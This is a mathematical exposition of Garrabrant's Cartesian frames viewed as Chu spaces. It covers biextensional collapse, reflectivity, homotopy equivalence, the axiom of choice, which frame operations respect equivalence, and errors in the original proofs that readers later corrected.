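Let 𝒮 consist of some of the frames over W and all the morphisms between them. A reflection of a frame C in 𝒮 is a frame C′ in 𝒮 with a morphism η from C to C′ such that every morphism from C to a frame D in 𝒮 equals u∘η for exactly one morphism u from C′ to D. In this sense, C′ is the best approximation to C within 𝒮. If every frame over W has a reflection in 𝒮, then 𝒮 is called reflective, and the rule that sends each frame to its reflection is called a reflector.

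For a coreflection, we reverse all the arrows. The morphism goes from C′ to C, and every morphism from a frame D in 𝒮 to C must factor uniquely through it.

The real numbers are a simple example, with an arrow from x to y whenever x ≤ y. Rounding up to an integer is a reflector, and rounding down is a coreflector. The reflection of 2.4 is 3, since every integer that is at least 2.4 is also at least 3, and its coreflection is 2.

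### Rows one way, columns the other

For a frame C = (A, E, ·), let (Â, E) be the frame we get by merging duplicate rows and leaving the columns alone. Without making any arbitrary choices, we can define a morphism q from C to (Â, E) whose forward map sends each option to its class and whose backward map is the identity on E.

We show that (Â, E) is the reflection of C in the frames without duplicate rows. It has no duplicate rows, since options from different classes differ in some column. Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to a frame D = (B, F, ⋆) without duplicate rows. If a₀ ~ a₁, then for every f in F

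g(a₀)⋆f = a₀·h(f) = a₁·h(f) = g(a₁)⋆f,

so g(a₀) and g(a₁) are duplicates in D and must be the same row. We can therefore define a map u from Â to B by u(â) = g(a). The pair (u, h) is a morphism from (Â, E) to D, because

â·h(f) = a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f = u(â)⋆f.

Following q with (u, h) gives (g, h). The morphism (u, h) is the only one with this property, since the forward map has to send â to g(a) and the backward map has to be h. So the frames without duplicate rows form a reflective subcategory.

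Transposition turns rows into columns and reverses morphisms, so the frames without duplicate columns are coreflective. The coreflection of C is (A, Ê), which is C with its duplicate columns merged. The morphism from (A, Ê) to C consists of the identity on A and the map that sends each environment e to its class ê. When C is R, this is the only morphism from L to R.

Merging rows gives a morphism out of C, while merging columns gives a morphism into C, because a morphism's two maps go in opposite directions. In both cases, merging gives a map from the old set to the set of classes. This is the morphism's forward map when we merge rows and its backward map when we merge columns.

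### Why biextensional frames are not reflective

A morphism from any frame to L selects a column that contains only w₀. R has two such columns, so it has two morphisms to L. A biextensional frame has no duplicate columns, so it has at most one such column and at most one morphism to L.

Suppose that R had a reflection C′ in the biextensional frames, with a morphism η from R to C′. Since L is biextensional, both morphisms from R to L would have to factor through η. But C′ has at most one morphism to L, so at most one morphism from R to L can factor through η. Therefore R has no reflection.

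This also answers the respondent's point about uniqueness. The definition allows C to have several morphisms to its reflection, so having two morphisms from R to L is not a fatal objection by itself. The definition does require the factorisation to be unique, but relaxing that requirement would not help, because here a factorisation fails to exist. For example, if η is the morphism that selects e₁, the morphism that selects e₂ does not factor through η, because the only morphism from L to itself is the identity.

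By transposition, the biextensional frames are not coreflective either. There are two morphisms from L to the column with w₀ in both cells, but at most one from L to any biextensional frame.

Duplicate columns cause the first failure. If C has no duplicate columns, its collapse merges only rows, so Ĉ is the reflection of C in the frames without duplicate rows and therefore also in the biextensional frames. For example, a topological space gives a frame with a row for each point and a column for each open set. No two columns agree, because different open sets differ in some point. The collapse merges points that lie in exactly the same open sets, which gives the Kolmogorov quotient, a standard example of a reflection.

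### The zigzag

The reader proposed a pair of morphisms in place of the missing one:

C → (Â, E) ← Ĉ.

The first morphism merges the rows of C. The second goes from Ĉ to (Â, E) because merging the columns of (Â, E) gives Ĉ. For R, the first is the identity and the second is the only morphism from L to R.

The zigzag is more useful when a frame has both duplicate rows and duplicate columns. In a two-by-two table filled with w₀, defining a morphism to the collapse requires choosing a column, and defining one from the collapse requires choosing a row. The zigzag avoids both choices by going through R. We merge the two rows to get R, then use the morphism from L to R.

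We can also merge the columns first, which gives a second zigzag:

C ← (A, Ê) → Ĉ.

The composite from (A, Ê) through C to (Â, E) sends each option to its class and, in the backward direction, each environment to its class. Going through Ĉ gives the same composite. The interface table of this morphism has the rows of (A, Ê) and the columns of (Â, E), and its cell for a and e holds a·e, so the table is C itself.

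### A single map, if both halves run forward

There is a canonical map from C to Ĉ if we drop the requirement that it be a morphism. Consider a pair of functions p: A → B and q: E → F, both running forward, such that

a·e = p(a)⋆q(e) for every a in A and e in E.

In the driver's example, requiring two forward maps was too weak because it put no constraint on the new "landslide" column. We can prevent this by requiring p and q to be surjections, so that they reach every row and column of D. We call such a pair a merging map.

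The map that sends each option and each environment to its class is a merging map from C to Ĉ. It is also universal, meaning that for any merging map (p, q) from C to a frame D, there is exactly one merging map from D to Ĉ whose composite with (p, q) is the map from C to Ĉ. This map must send p(a) to â and q(e) to ê. It is well defined because if p(a₀) = p(a₁), then a₀·e = a₁·e for every e, so p can identify only duplicates, and the same is true of q.

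Merging maps also give another test for equivalence. Two frames have isomorphic collapses exactly when some third table has merging maps onto both. If such a table exists, both frames have the same collapse as it does. Conversely, if the collapses are isomorphic, we can build the table with a row for each pair of matching rows and a column for each pair of matching columns. For the three-by-three frames T₁ and T₂, this gives:

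| | e₁, f₁ | e₁, f₃ | e₂, f₂ | e₃, f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁, b₂** | w₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| **a₃, b₂** | w₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| **a₂, b₁** | w₂ | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |
| **a₂, b₃** | w₂ | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |

Reading only the first label of each row and column gives the map onto T₁, and reading only the second gives the map onto T₂.

Higher category theory has a principle of the same form. According to *equivalence via surjections* (2025), two categorical structures are equivalent exactly when a zigzag of "strict surjective equivalences" connects them, and we can shorten any such zigzag to a single structure that maps onto both.

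### The collapse of a morphism

The collapse applies to morphisms as well as frames. Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to D. We have seen that g sends duplicate rows to duplicate rows, and by transposition h sends duplicate columns to duplicate columns. We can therefore define a map ĝ that sends the class of a to the class of g(a), and a map ĥ that sends the class of f to the class of h(f). The pair (ĝ, ĥ) is a morphism from Ĉ to D̂, because

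â·ĥ(f̂) = a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f = ĝ(â)⋆f̂.

The collapse preserves identities and composition, so it is a functor.

Two morphisms from C to D have the same collapse exactly when they are homotopic. By the theorem on homotopic morphisms, (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) are homotopic exactly when g₀(a) and g₁(a) are duplicates for every a, which is equivalent to ĝ₀ = ĝ₁. The backward maps ĥ₀ and ĥ₁ are then equal too, because each map of a morphism between biextensional frames determines the other.

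This gives a shorter proof of one half of the equivalence theorem. If morphisms φ and ψ make C and D homotopy equivalent, their two composites are homotopic to identities. The collapses of the composites are therefore identities, so the collapses of φ and ψ are inverse to each other and Ĉ ≅ D̂.

With the functor, we can also say exactly what is wrong with choosing a morphism from each frame to its collapse. A choice of morphisms η_C from C to Ĉ, one for every frame C, is natural if

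φ̂∘η_C = η_D∘φ

for every morphism φ from C to D. In words, we can collapse and then apply φ̂, or apply φ and then collapse, with the same result. No choice is natural. Take φ to be the exchange σ of the two columns of R. Its collapse is the identity on L, so naturality would require η_R = η_R∘σ, but putting σ first turns each morphism from R to L into the other.

### Frames up to homotopy

If we treat homotopic morphisms as equal, we get the category of frames up to homotopy. Two frames are isomorphic in this category exactly when they are homotopy equivalent, because the two composites of the morphisms between them only have to be homotopic to identities.

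In this category there is exactly one morphism from R to L, because the two original morphisms have the same forward map and are therefore homotopic. In general, all morphisms from C to Ĉ that send each option to its class have the same forward map, so they are homotopic whichever environments they select. Up to homotopy, they are a single isomorphism.

The map η is also natural. For any morphism φ = (g, h) from C to D, both φ̂∘η_C and η_D∘φ send an option a to the class of g(a), so the two composites are homotopic.

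So the respondent's claim is true for frames up to homotopy, where every frame C is isomorphic to its collapse Ĉ. But because of that isomorphism, the word "reflector" doesn't mean much there. A reflector usually gives a best approximation that loses something, as when 3 stands in for 2.4.

Barr and Pratt write Chu for the category of all Chu spaces and chu for the category of biextensional ones, so let chu(W) be the category of biextensional frames over W. The collapse gives an equivalence from the category of frames up to homotopy to chu(W). An equivalence of categories is a functor that maps the morphisms between any two objects one-to-one onto the morphisms between their images, and reaches every object of the second category up to isomorphism.

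The second condition holds because every biextensional frame is isomorphic to its own collapse. For the first, we already know that two morphisms have the same collapse only if they are homotopic. We still have to show that every morphism (u, v) from Ĉ to D̂ is the collapse of some morphism from C to D. For each option a of C, let g(a) be a member of the class u(â), and for each environment f of D, let h(f) be a member of the class v(f̂). Then

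a·h(f) = â·v(f̂) = u(â)⋆f̂ = g(a)⋆f,

so (g, h) is a morphism, and its collapse is (u, v).

For finite frames, this construction also lets us count the morphisms whose collapse is (u, v). We multiply the sizes of the classes u(â), one for each option a of C, and the sizes of the classes v(f̂), one for each environment f of D. This agrees with our count for the coin game with a choice of hands, where 16 morphisms collapse to the identity on M and 4 to the swap.

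We could therefore study only biextensional frames, whose morphisms need no notion of homotopy, without losing anything up to equivalence. But an operation on frames may produce duplicates, so we would have to collapse the result each time.

### The axiom of choice

The construction of (g, h) selects members of classes, as did the proof that C ≃ Ĉ. As Garrabrant remarks in *Biextensional Equivalence*, "the choice does not matter," but in an infinite frame we also need to know that a function making all the choices exists.

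The axiom of choice guarantees this. One standard form is that every surjection p: E → S has a section, meaning a function s: S → E with p(s(x)) = x for every x in S. Most mathematicians accept the axiom, but it does not follow from the other usual axioms of set theory.

The statement that every frame is homotopy equivalent to its collapse implies the axiom of choice. To prove this, let p: E → S be any surjection. Take S as the set of worlds, and let C be the frame with a single option a, with E as its set of environments, and with

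a·e = p(e).

Two environments are duplicates exactly when p sends them to the same element of S, so the collapse of C is the bystander's frame 1_S, up to labels. If C is homotopy equivalent to its collapse, there is a morphism from C to 1_S. Let s: S → E be its backward map. In 1_S the environment x yields the world x, so the morphism condition is

a·s(x) = x, which means p(s(x)) = x.

So s is a section of p. Since p was an arbitrary surjection, the axiom of choice follows. The frame R is the case where E has two elements and S has one.

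Bertrand Russell's example of shoes and socks shows when the axiom of choice matters. Suppose the environment selects a shoe from infinitely many pairs, and the world records only which pair it came from. A morphism to the collapse has to select one shoe from each pair, and we can always select the left one. With socks, nothing distinguishes the two members of a pair, so we have no such rule. Without the axiom, there may be no morphism from the sock frame to its collapse.

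The proof uses as many worlds as S has elements, but two worlds are enough. Given p: E → S, let each subset T of S be an option and each element e of E an environment, and let the world be 1 if p(e) belongs to T and 0 otherwise. Again, two environments are duplicates exactly when p sends them to the same element, because if p(e₀) and p(e₁) differ, the columns for e₀ and e₁ differ in the row for T = {p(e₀)}.

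Suppose that (g, h) from C to Ĉ and (j, k) from Ĉ to C make this frame homotopy equivalent to its collapse. To define s(x), take any e with p(e) = x and let s(x) = h(k(e)). Another choice of e gives the same result, since k sends duplicate columns to duplicate columns and Ĉ has none. The round trip from C is homotopic to the identity, so h(k(e)) is a duplicate of e. Hence p(s(x)) = x, and s is a section. (If there is only one possible world, we never need the axiom. Each side of the table has at most one class, and selecting a member of a single class takes one step.)

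Homotopy equivalent frames have isomorphic collapses even without the axiom of choice, because the short proof above requires no choices. The converse, that all frames with isomorphic collapses are homotopy equivalent, is equivalent to the axiom. To avoid the axiom, one can define equivalence by isomorphic collapses, as Garrabrant and colleagues do, or by zigzags or merging maps, which also require no choices.

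### Separated and extensional

The row and column results are older than the discussion under Garrabrant's post. In the literature on Chu spaces, a table without duplicate rows is called "separated" and a table without duplicate columns is called "extensional". *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* traces both conditions to Barr, under slightly different names, and notes that every Chu space has a quotient with both properties. *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces*, a 1999 paper that Pratt co-wrote, already uses "biextensional" and "biextensional collapse" in the same sense as Garrabrant.

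Barr's *The separated extensional Chu category* (1998) proves that the separated objects are reflective, and the dual result for extensional objects follows at once. Barr works in general categories, whose objects need not have elements, so the proof uses factorisations instead of comparing individual rows. In a table, each option's row is a function from E to W. The map that sends each option to its row factors into a surjection from A onto the set of distinct rows, followed by an injection from that set into the set of all functions from E to W. Replacing A with the set of distinct rows gives (Â, E).

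Barr also shows that, under a mild condition on the factorisations, the biextensional objects are reflective within the extensional ones and coreflective within the separated ones. This agrees with the example of topological spaces, whose frames are extensional.

In this general setting, the order in which we treat the two sides can matter. It does not matter if combining a surjection with any fixed object always gives another surjection. This holds for sets, since if E → Ê is onto, so is A × E → A × Ê. Barr gives an example where the order matters, using Banach spaces, which are vector spaces with a notion of length and no missing limits. For these spaces, making one side separated means replacing its elements by their "rows", measured by how strongly they act on the other side, and then adding any missing limits. The example pairs two copies of the space of sequences with a finite sum of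 absolute values, and the cell for sequences a and b holds the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ. The length of a, measured by its effect on b, is the size of its largest entry instead of the sum of the sizes. A sequence with n entries equal to 1/n and the rest 0 has length 1 by the old measure and 1/n by the new one. Treating the first copy therefore enlarges it, and the second copy then needs no change. Starting with the second copy enlarges that one instead, so the two results differ.

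Logic provides another example of the two conditions. *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* describes a logic as a table with a row for each model, a column for each sentence, and entries that record whether each sentence is true in each model. The table is extensional if no two different sentences are logically equivalent. Ordinary languages never satisfy this condition, since "it is raining" is equivalent to "it is not the case that it is not raining". A morphism from such a table to its collapse has to choose one sentence from each class of equivalent sentences. The morphism in the other direction, from the table with its columns merged, only has to send each sentence to its class.

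Mackey's pairs of vector spaces already involved merging in 1945. One space, E, contains the vectors, and the other, F, contains functionals, which assign a number to each vector. Two vectors v and v′ have the same row exactly when every functional in F sends v − v′ to 0. As Barr recounts, Mackey allowed such duplicates among the vectors but not among the functionals. Transposing a pair turns its vectors into functionals, which could break this rule, so Mackey defined the dual of (E, F) as (F, E/E₀), where E₀ contains the vectors that every functional sends to 0. Dividing by E₀ merges exactly the vectors with identical rows.

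## Giving up one of two identical options: which operations respect equivalence

Let G be the frame of the umbrella agent with a black and a blue umbrella, over worlds that leave out the colour:

| G | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **black** | ur | us |
| **blue** | ur | us |
| **none** | nr | ns |

If the agent gives up the black umbrella, it loses nothing, because the blue one leads to the same worlds, and the remaining table is equivalent to G. In the collapse Ĝ, however, black and blue form a single row, "umbrella". Giving up that row leaves only the row (nr, ns), so the agent can no longer carry an umbrella.

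An operation F on frames respects equivalence if C ≃ D always implies F(C) ≃ F(D). If F gives equivalent results on isomorphic frames, we only need to check that F(C) ≃ F(Ĉ) for every frame C. Then C ≃ D gives

F(C) ≃ F(Ĉ) ≃ F(D̂) ≃ F(D).

Deleting a row by name does not respect equivalence, because "black" names one of two identical rows in G but the only copy of that row in Ĝ.

### Naming worlds instead of rows

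Garrabrant gives two definitions of committing. The first, which we have used so far, takes a set of options to keep or give up. The second takes a set S of worlds. Committing to S keeps the options whose rows contain only worlds in S, and giving up S deletes only those options.

With S = {ur, us}, committing to S keeps "black" and "blue" in G and "umbrella" in Ĝ. Giving up S leaves only "none" in both frames. Neither operation can delete the black row and keep the blue one, whatever set of worlds is chosen, because the two rows contain the same worlds.

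An agent that gives up S promises not to force the world into S, which is weaker than promising to keep the world out of S. For example, let S = {ur, ns}, the worlds in which the umbrella matches the weather. No row of G lies inside S, so giving up S changes nothing. But every row has a cell in S, so committing to the complement of S would delete the whole agent.

To prove that both operations respect equivalence, let (g, h) from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) and (j, k) from D to C make the frames homotopy equivalent. If row a of C lies inside S, then for every f in F

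g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) ∈ S,

so row g(a) of D lies inside S too. In the same way, j takes rows inside S to rows inside S. We can therefore restrict g and j to the rows we keep and leave h and k as they are. The restricted pairs are still morphisms, because they have to satisfy only some of the original equations. Each round trip still takes every row to a copy of itself, so committing to S gives equivalent frames.

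For giving up S, let a be a row of C that does not lie inside S, so that a·e ∉ S for some e. Then

g(a)⋆k(e) = j(g(a))·e = a·e ∉ S,

so g(a) does not lie inside S either. The same holds for j, and the rest of the proof is as before.

This half of the proof relies on the round trip, because morphisms in both directions are not enough. The handshake frame K and the one-cell frame L have morphisms in both directions, but giving up {w₀} deletes "refuse" from K and leaves the row (w₀, w₁), while it deletes the only row of L.

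The second definition can express fewer commitments. In the coin game M, both rows contain w₀ and w₁, so any set of worlds keeps both rows or neither, and the agent cannot commit to heads. To allow this commitment, we could include the side of the coin in the worlds. Or we could keep naming rows but require that a set of options contain all the copies of a row or none. This also respects equivalence, since it amounts to naming rows of the collapse. But such a set of options belongs to a particular frame, whereas Garrabrant wanted operations that apply to any frame over W.

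### The row-based definitions of 2021

Garrabrant and colleagues define committing and three related operations only in terms of rows. They remark, without proof, that all four are well defined up to equivalence. This remark is false if giving up "black" in G has to correspond to giving up its class in Ĝ.

On a more generous reading, it means that if we can get a table from C by deleting rows, we can also get it, up to equivalence, by deleting rows from any frame D equivalent to C. This is true because for each row a we keep in C, we can keep the row g(a) in D, which corresponds to the same row of the collapse. If we delete the black umbrella from G, we match this by deleting nothing from Ĝ. By transposition, the same is true of assuming, which deletes columns.

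Even the generous reading fails for externalizing, which moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. We divide the options into groups. The environment then chooses the group, and the agent chooses a function q that picks one member from each group. Each new row is one such q, each new column pairs a group x with an old environment e, and the cell where they meet holds q(x)·e.

Divide G's options into the groups {black} and {blue, none}. If the environment selects the first group, the agent has to take the black umbrella. If it selects the second, the agent can take the blue one or go without:

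| | {black}, rain | {black}, sun | {blue, none}, rain | {blue, none}, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **blue from the second group** | ur | us | ur | us |
| **none from the second group** | ur | us | nr | ns |

This table has no duplicates. Ĝ has only two options, which can be grouped in two ways. If each option has its own group, externalizing gives a single row with four cells. If both share a group, it gives Ĝ again, with two columns. Neither result is equivalent to the table above. Transposing the example gives a counterexample for internalizing, which moves part of the environment's choice into the agent.

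We can again repair the definition by stating it in terms of worlds. Given a partition V of the worlds, we put two options in the same group if, in every column, their worlds lie in the same part of V. Copies of a row then always fall into the same group. Garrabrant proved in 2020 that this version of externalizing respects equivalence, and the 2021 remark may refer to that result. If V separates worlds only by whether the agent carries an umbrella, the groups in G are {black, blue} and {none}. After externalizing, someone else decides whether the agent takes an umbrella, and both G and Ĝ become, up to equivalence, the frame of a bystander facing four possible worlds.

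The definitions of subagents in the 2021 paper avoid the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues call C a multiplicative subagent of D if there are sets X, Y and Z and a function from X × Y × Z to W such that

C ≃ (X, Y × Z) and D ≃ (X × Y, Z),

where the function fills the cells of both tables. D's agent is like a team of two, and C shows the situation of one member, with the other moved into the environment. Since the definition uses ≃, we may add copies of D's rows before splitting its choice in two. The two-by-four table is therefore a multiplicative subagent of Ĝ as well as of G, although we can't get it from Ĝ by grouping Ĝ's own options.

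### Sums, products and teams

Garrabrant proves that all of the following operations respect equivalence, provided that S is a set of worlds and V a partition of the worlds:

| Operation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dual, C* | the agent and the environment change places |
| sum, C ⊕ D | the agent chooses which of two frames to play |
| product, C & D | the environment chooses which of two frames to play |
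| tensor, C ⊗ D | two agents act as one team |
| committing to S | the agent promises that the world will be in S |
| assuming S | the environment promises that the world will be in S |
| externalizing V | the environment takes over the agent's choice between parts of V |
| internalizing V | the agent takes over the environment's choice between parts of V |

This holds for the dual because merging duplicates and then transposing gives the same table as transposing and then merging. In the transposed table, assuming S becomes committing to S, and internalizing V becomes externalizing V, so the results for assuming and internalizing follow by transposition.

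Assuming can restore an agent's control. If the umbrella table has a meteor column with m in every row, the agent controls nothing. Giving up {m} on the environment's side deletes that column, and the agent again controls whether it carries an umbrella.

Let C = (A, E, ·) and P = (X, Y, ⋄). Column (e, y) of their sum C ⊕ P has the entry a·e in each row a from C and x⋄y in each row x from P.

We compare C ⊕ P with Ĉ ⊕ P̂ by sending each option to its class and each column (e, y) to (ê, ŷ). These maps reach every row and column of Ĉ ⊕ P̂. They also preserve the cells, because

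a·e = â·ê and x⋄y = x̂⋄ŷ.

So they form a merging map, and the two sums are equivalent. If C ≃ C′ and P ≃ P′, then the collapses are isomorphic in pairs, and

C ⊕ P ≃ Ĉ ⊕ P̂ ≅ Ĉ′ ⊕ P̂′ ≃ C′ ⊕ P′.

Garrabrant's proof instead builds morphisms between C ⊕ P and C′ ⊕ P. The forward map applies g to C's options and fixes P's options, and the backward map applies h to the first component of the pair that indexes each column. A round trip then takes every row to an identical row. The result for the product follows by transposition, since C & P is the dual of C* ⊕ P*.

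A sum can have more columns than we want. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, the eighth post in Garrabrant's series, uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Let the worlds be Alice's payoffs: 2 if she and Bob both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only Alice defects and 0 if only Bob does. If Alice commits to cooperating, her frame is the row (2, 0), and if she commits to defecting, it is (3, 1). We might expect the sum of these two frames to be Alice's original frame, but it is:

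| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Bob can't see Alice's move, so the last two columns don't belong in her situation. Collapsing the frame doesn't remove them, because they are not duplicates. A sub-sum leaves out some columns of the sum, but keeps enough that the rows from each original frame still form a table equivalent to that frame. Here each row must keep both of its payoffs, and 7 of the 16 sets of columns meet this condition. One of these sets gives Alice's original frame.

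Two frames can have several sub-sums, so sub-sums respect equivalence in a slightly different sense. If C ≃ C′ and P ≃ P′, then every sub-sum of C and P is equivalent to some sub-sum of C′ and P′. The post proves this and a similar result for teams. As first published, the theorem mistakenly ended with C and P instead of C′ and P′, which made it trivial. A reader pointed out that the proof established the stronger, correct statement.

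### What a team can know about its members

The tensor C ⊗ P has a row for each pair (a, x) of an option of C and an option of P. A column of the team's table has to say what environment each member faces, given the other's choice, and both members must expect the same world. This is exactly what a morphism from C to P* does, so the tensor has one column for each such morphism (g, h). Its cells are

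(a, x) ⋄ (g, h) = a·h(x),

where ⋄ now denotes the tensor's evaluation function.

These cells are also the cells of the morphism's interface table, so two columns of the tensor are duplicates exactly when their morphisms are homotopic. Sending every option to its class and every morphism to its collapse gives a merging map from C ⊗ P to Ĉ ⊗ P̂. The map reaches every column because each morphism between the collapsed frames is the collapse of some morphism between the originals. So the tensor respects equivalence, by the same argument as for the sum.

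This also limits what the tensor can take into account. In Garrabrant's example, Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party, and the majority decides. If the worlds record only whether the party happens, Jack's frame collapses to:

| | party fails anyway | Jack decides | party happens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **for** | no | yes | yes |
| **against** | no | no | yes |

Kate's frame collapses to the same table. Suppose that, after the vote, chance determines whether the majority decides or one of the three becomes dictator. Jack's and Kate's frames still collapse to this table, so the tensor must give equivalent results for both voting systems.

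Under simple majority rule, the team of Jack and Kate faces only two environments, one for each way Luke can vote. The tensor's collapse has six: those two, one in which Jack is dictator, one in which Kate is dictator, and two in which Luke is dictator, voting for or against. The tensor includes every way the two frames could fit together, and once we have dropped the votes from the worlds, the frames no longer contain the information that would rule out the extra four environments. A sub-tensor can omit them, but we have to look at the situation, not just the two frames, to decide which environments to omit.

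### Choosing an option at random

Equivalence does not preserve the number of options or anything that depends on it. For example, an agent that chooses a row uniformly at random takes an umbrella with probability 2/3 in G, where two of the three rows are umbrella rows, but with probability 1/2 in Ĝ.

Frames contain no probabilities, so this does not contradict any theorem about them. But anyone who adds probabilities has to decide how merging rows affects them. One rule is to collapse the frame and then give each remaining row the same probability. This respects equivalence, but the result depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If we add the umbrella's colour to the worlds, the black and blue rows no longer merge, and the probability of taking an umbrella rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

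Another rule makes the probabilities part of the frame and adds them when rows merge. If the three options of G have probability 1/3 each, "umbrella" gets 2/3 and "none" gets 1/3. Under this rule, the colour makes no difference to the probability of taking an umbrella. However, two frames are then equivalent only if corresponding rows of their collapses also have the same probability, so G with equal probabilities is no longer equivalent to Ĝ with equal probabilities.

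The same choice arises for environments, and there it can change which option is best. If rain, cloud and sun are equally likely, the driver's seaside road has an expected value of (1 + 5 + 7)/3, or about 4.3, so she should take the highway, which is always worth 5. Now split sun into three identical columns, say for three wind directions that don't affect her. If we give all five columns equal probability, the expected value becomes

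(1 + 5 + 7 + 7 + 7)/5 = 5.4,

and she should take the seaside road. If the three sunny columns instead share the original probability of 1/3, nothing changes. Garrabrant and colleagues, who would like to add a probability measure over environments, would therefore do best to let probabilities add up when columns merge. The expected value of each option is then the same before and after the collapse.

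### Corrections and computer-checked proofs

Many proofs in Garrabrant's series consist of the single word "Trivial", and readers found mistakes behind some of them. One mistaken claim was that the agent of a sum controls exactly the sets that at least one of the original agents controls. In the comments, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample that amounts to the sum of K and K′, the handshake frame and its copy with the two worlds exchanged. K's agent can force only w₀ and the agent of K′ can force only w₁, so neither controls anything. An agent that can choose between the two frames can force either world, so it controls which one occurs. Garrabrant deleted the claim and commented, "This is the danger of 'Trivial' proofs." The theory originally dealt only with ensuring, for which the corresponding claim holds except for null, and Garrabrant added control later.

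Other errors came from confusing equivalence with isomorphism or equality. Garrabrant shows that an agent observes a set S exactly when its frame is equivalent to the product of two frames, one with all its worlds in S and one with all its worlds outside S. For example, an agent who sees the weather before choosing whether to carry an umbrella has a frame with four rows. Assuming rain gives a frame with four rows and one column, and so does assuming sun. The product of these two frames has a row for every pair of rows, so it has 4 · 4 = 16 rows. This product collapses to the original frame but is not isomorphic to it.

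A later proof about observation included an isomorphism of this kind. A reader objected that the two sides have different numbers of options, and Garrabrant replaced the isomorphism (≅) with biextensional equivalence (≃). The reader then proved, with help from Rohin Shah, that the equivalence holds for any two disjoint sets the agent observes.

The same proof had a more serious gap. At one step, a backward map h assigned a column h(b) to each option b of a second frame, and the proof required all these columns to be the same. The equations implied only that the columns had the same entries, so they could still be different copies. A reader repaired the proof, again with Shah's help, by collapsing the frames at the start. This is allowed because the theorem is stated only up to equivalence, and it fixes the gap because two columns with the same entries in a collapsed frame are the same column.

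Empty frames also caused a problem when Garrabrant compared several definitions of observation that were supposed to agree. A reader found that null satisfies one definition and fails another. Adding an exception for frames without options fixed this.

Proof assistants can catch such errors because every step, including the empty cases, must follow from explicit definitions. One reader encoded one of Garrabrant's examples in Avalog, an experimental theorem prover, and suggested using it to check some of the proofs. DeepMind has published a more extensive formalisation of the series in the proof assistant HOL.
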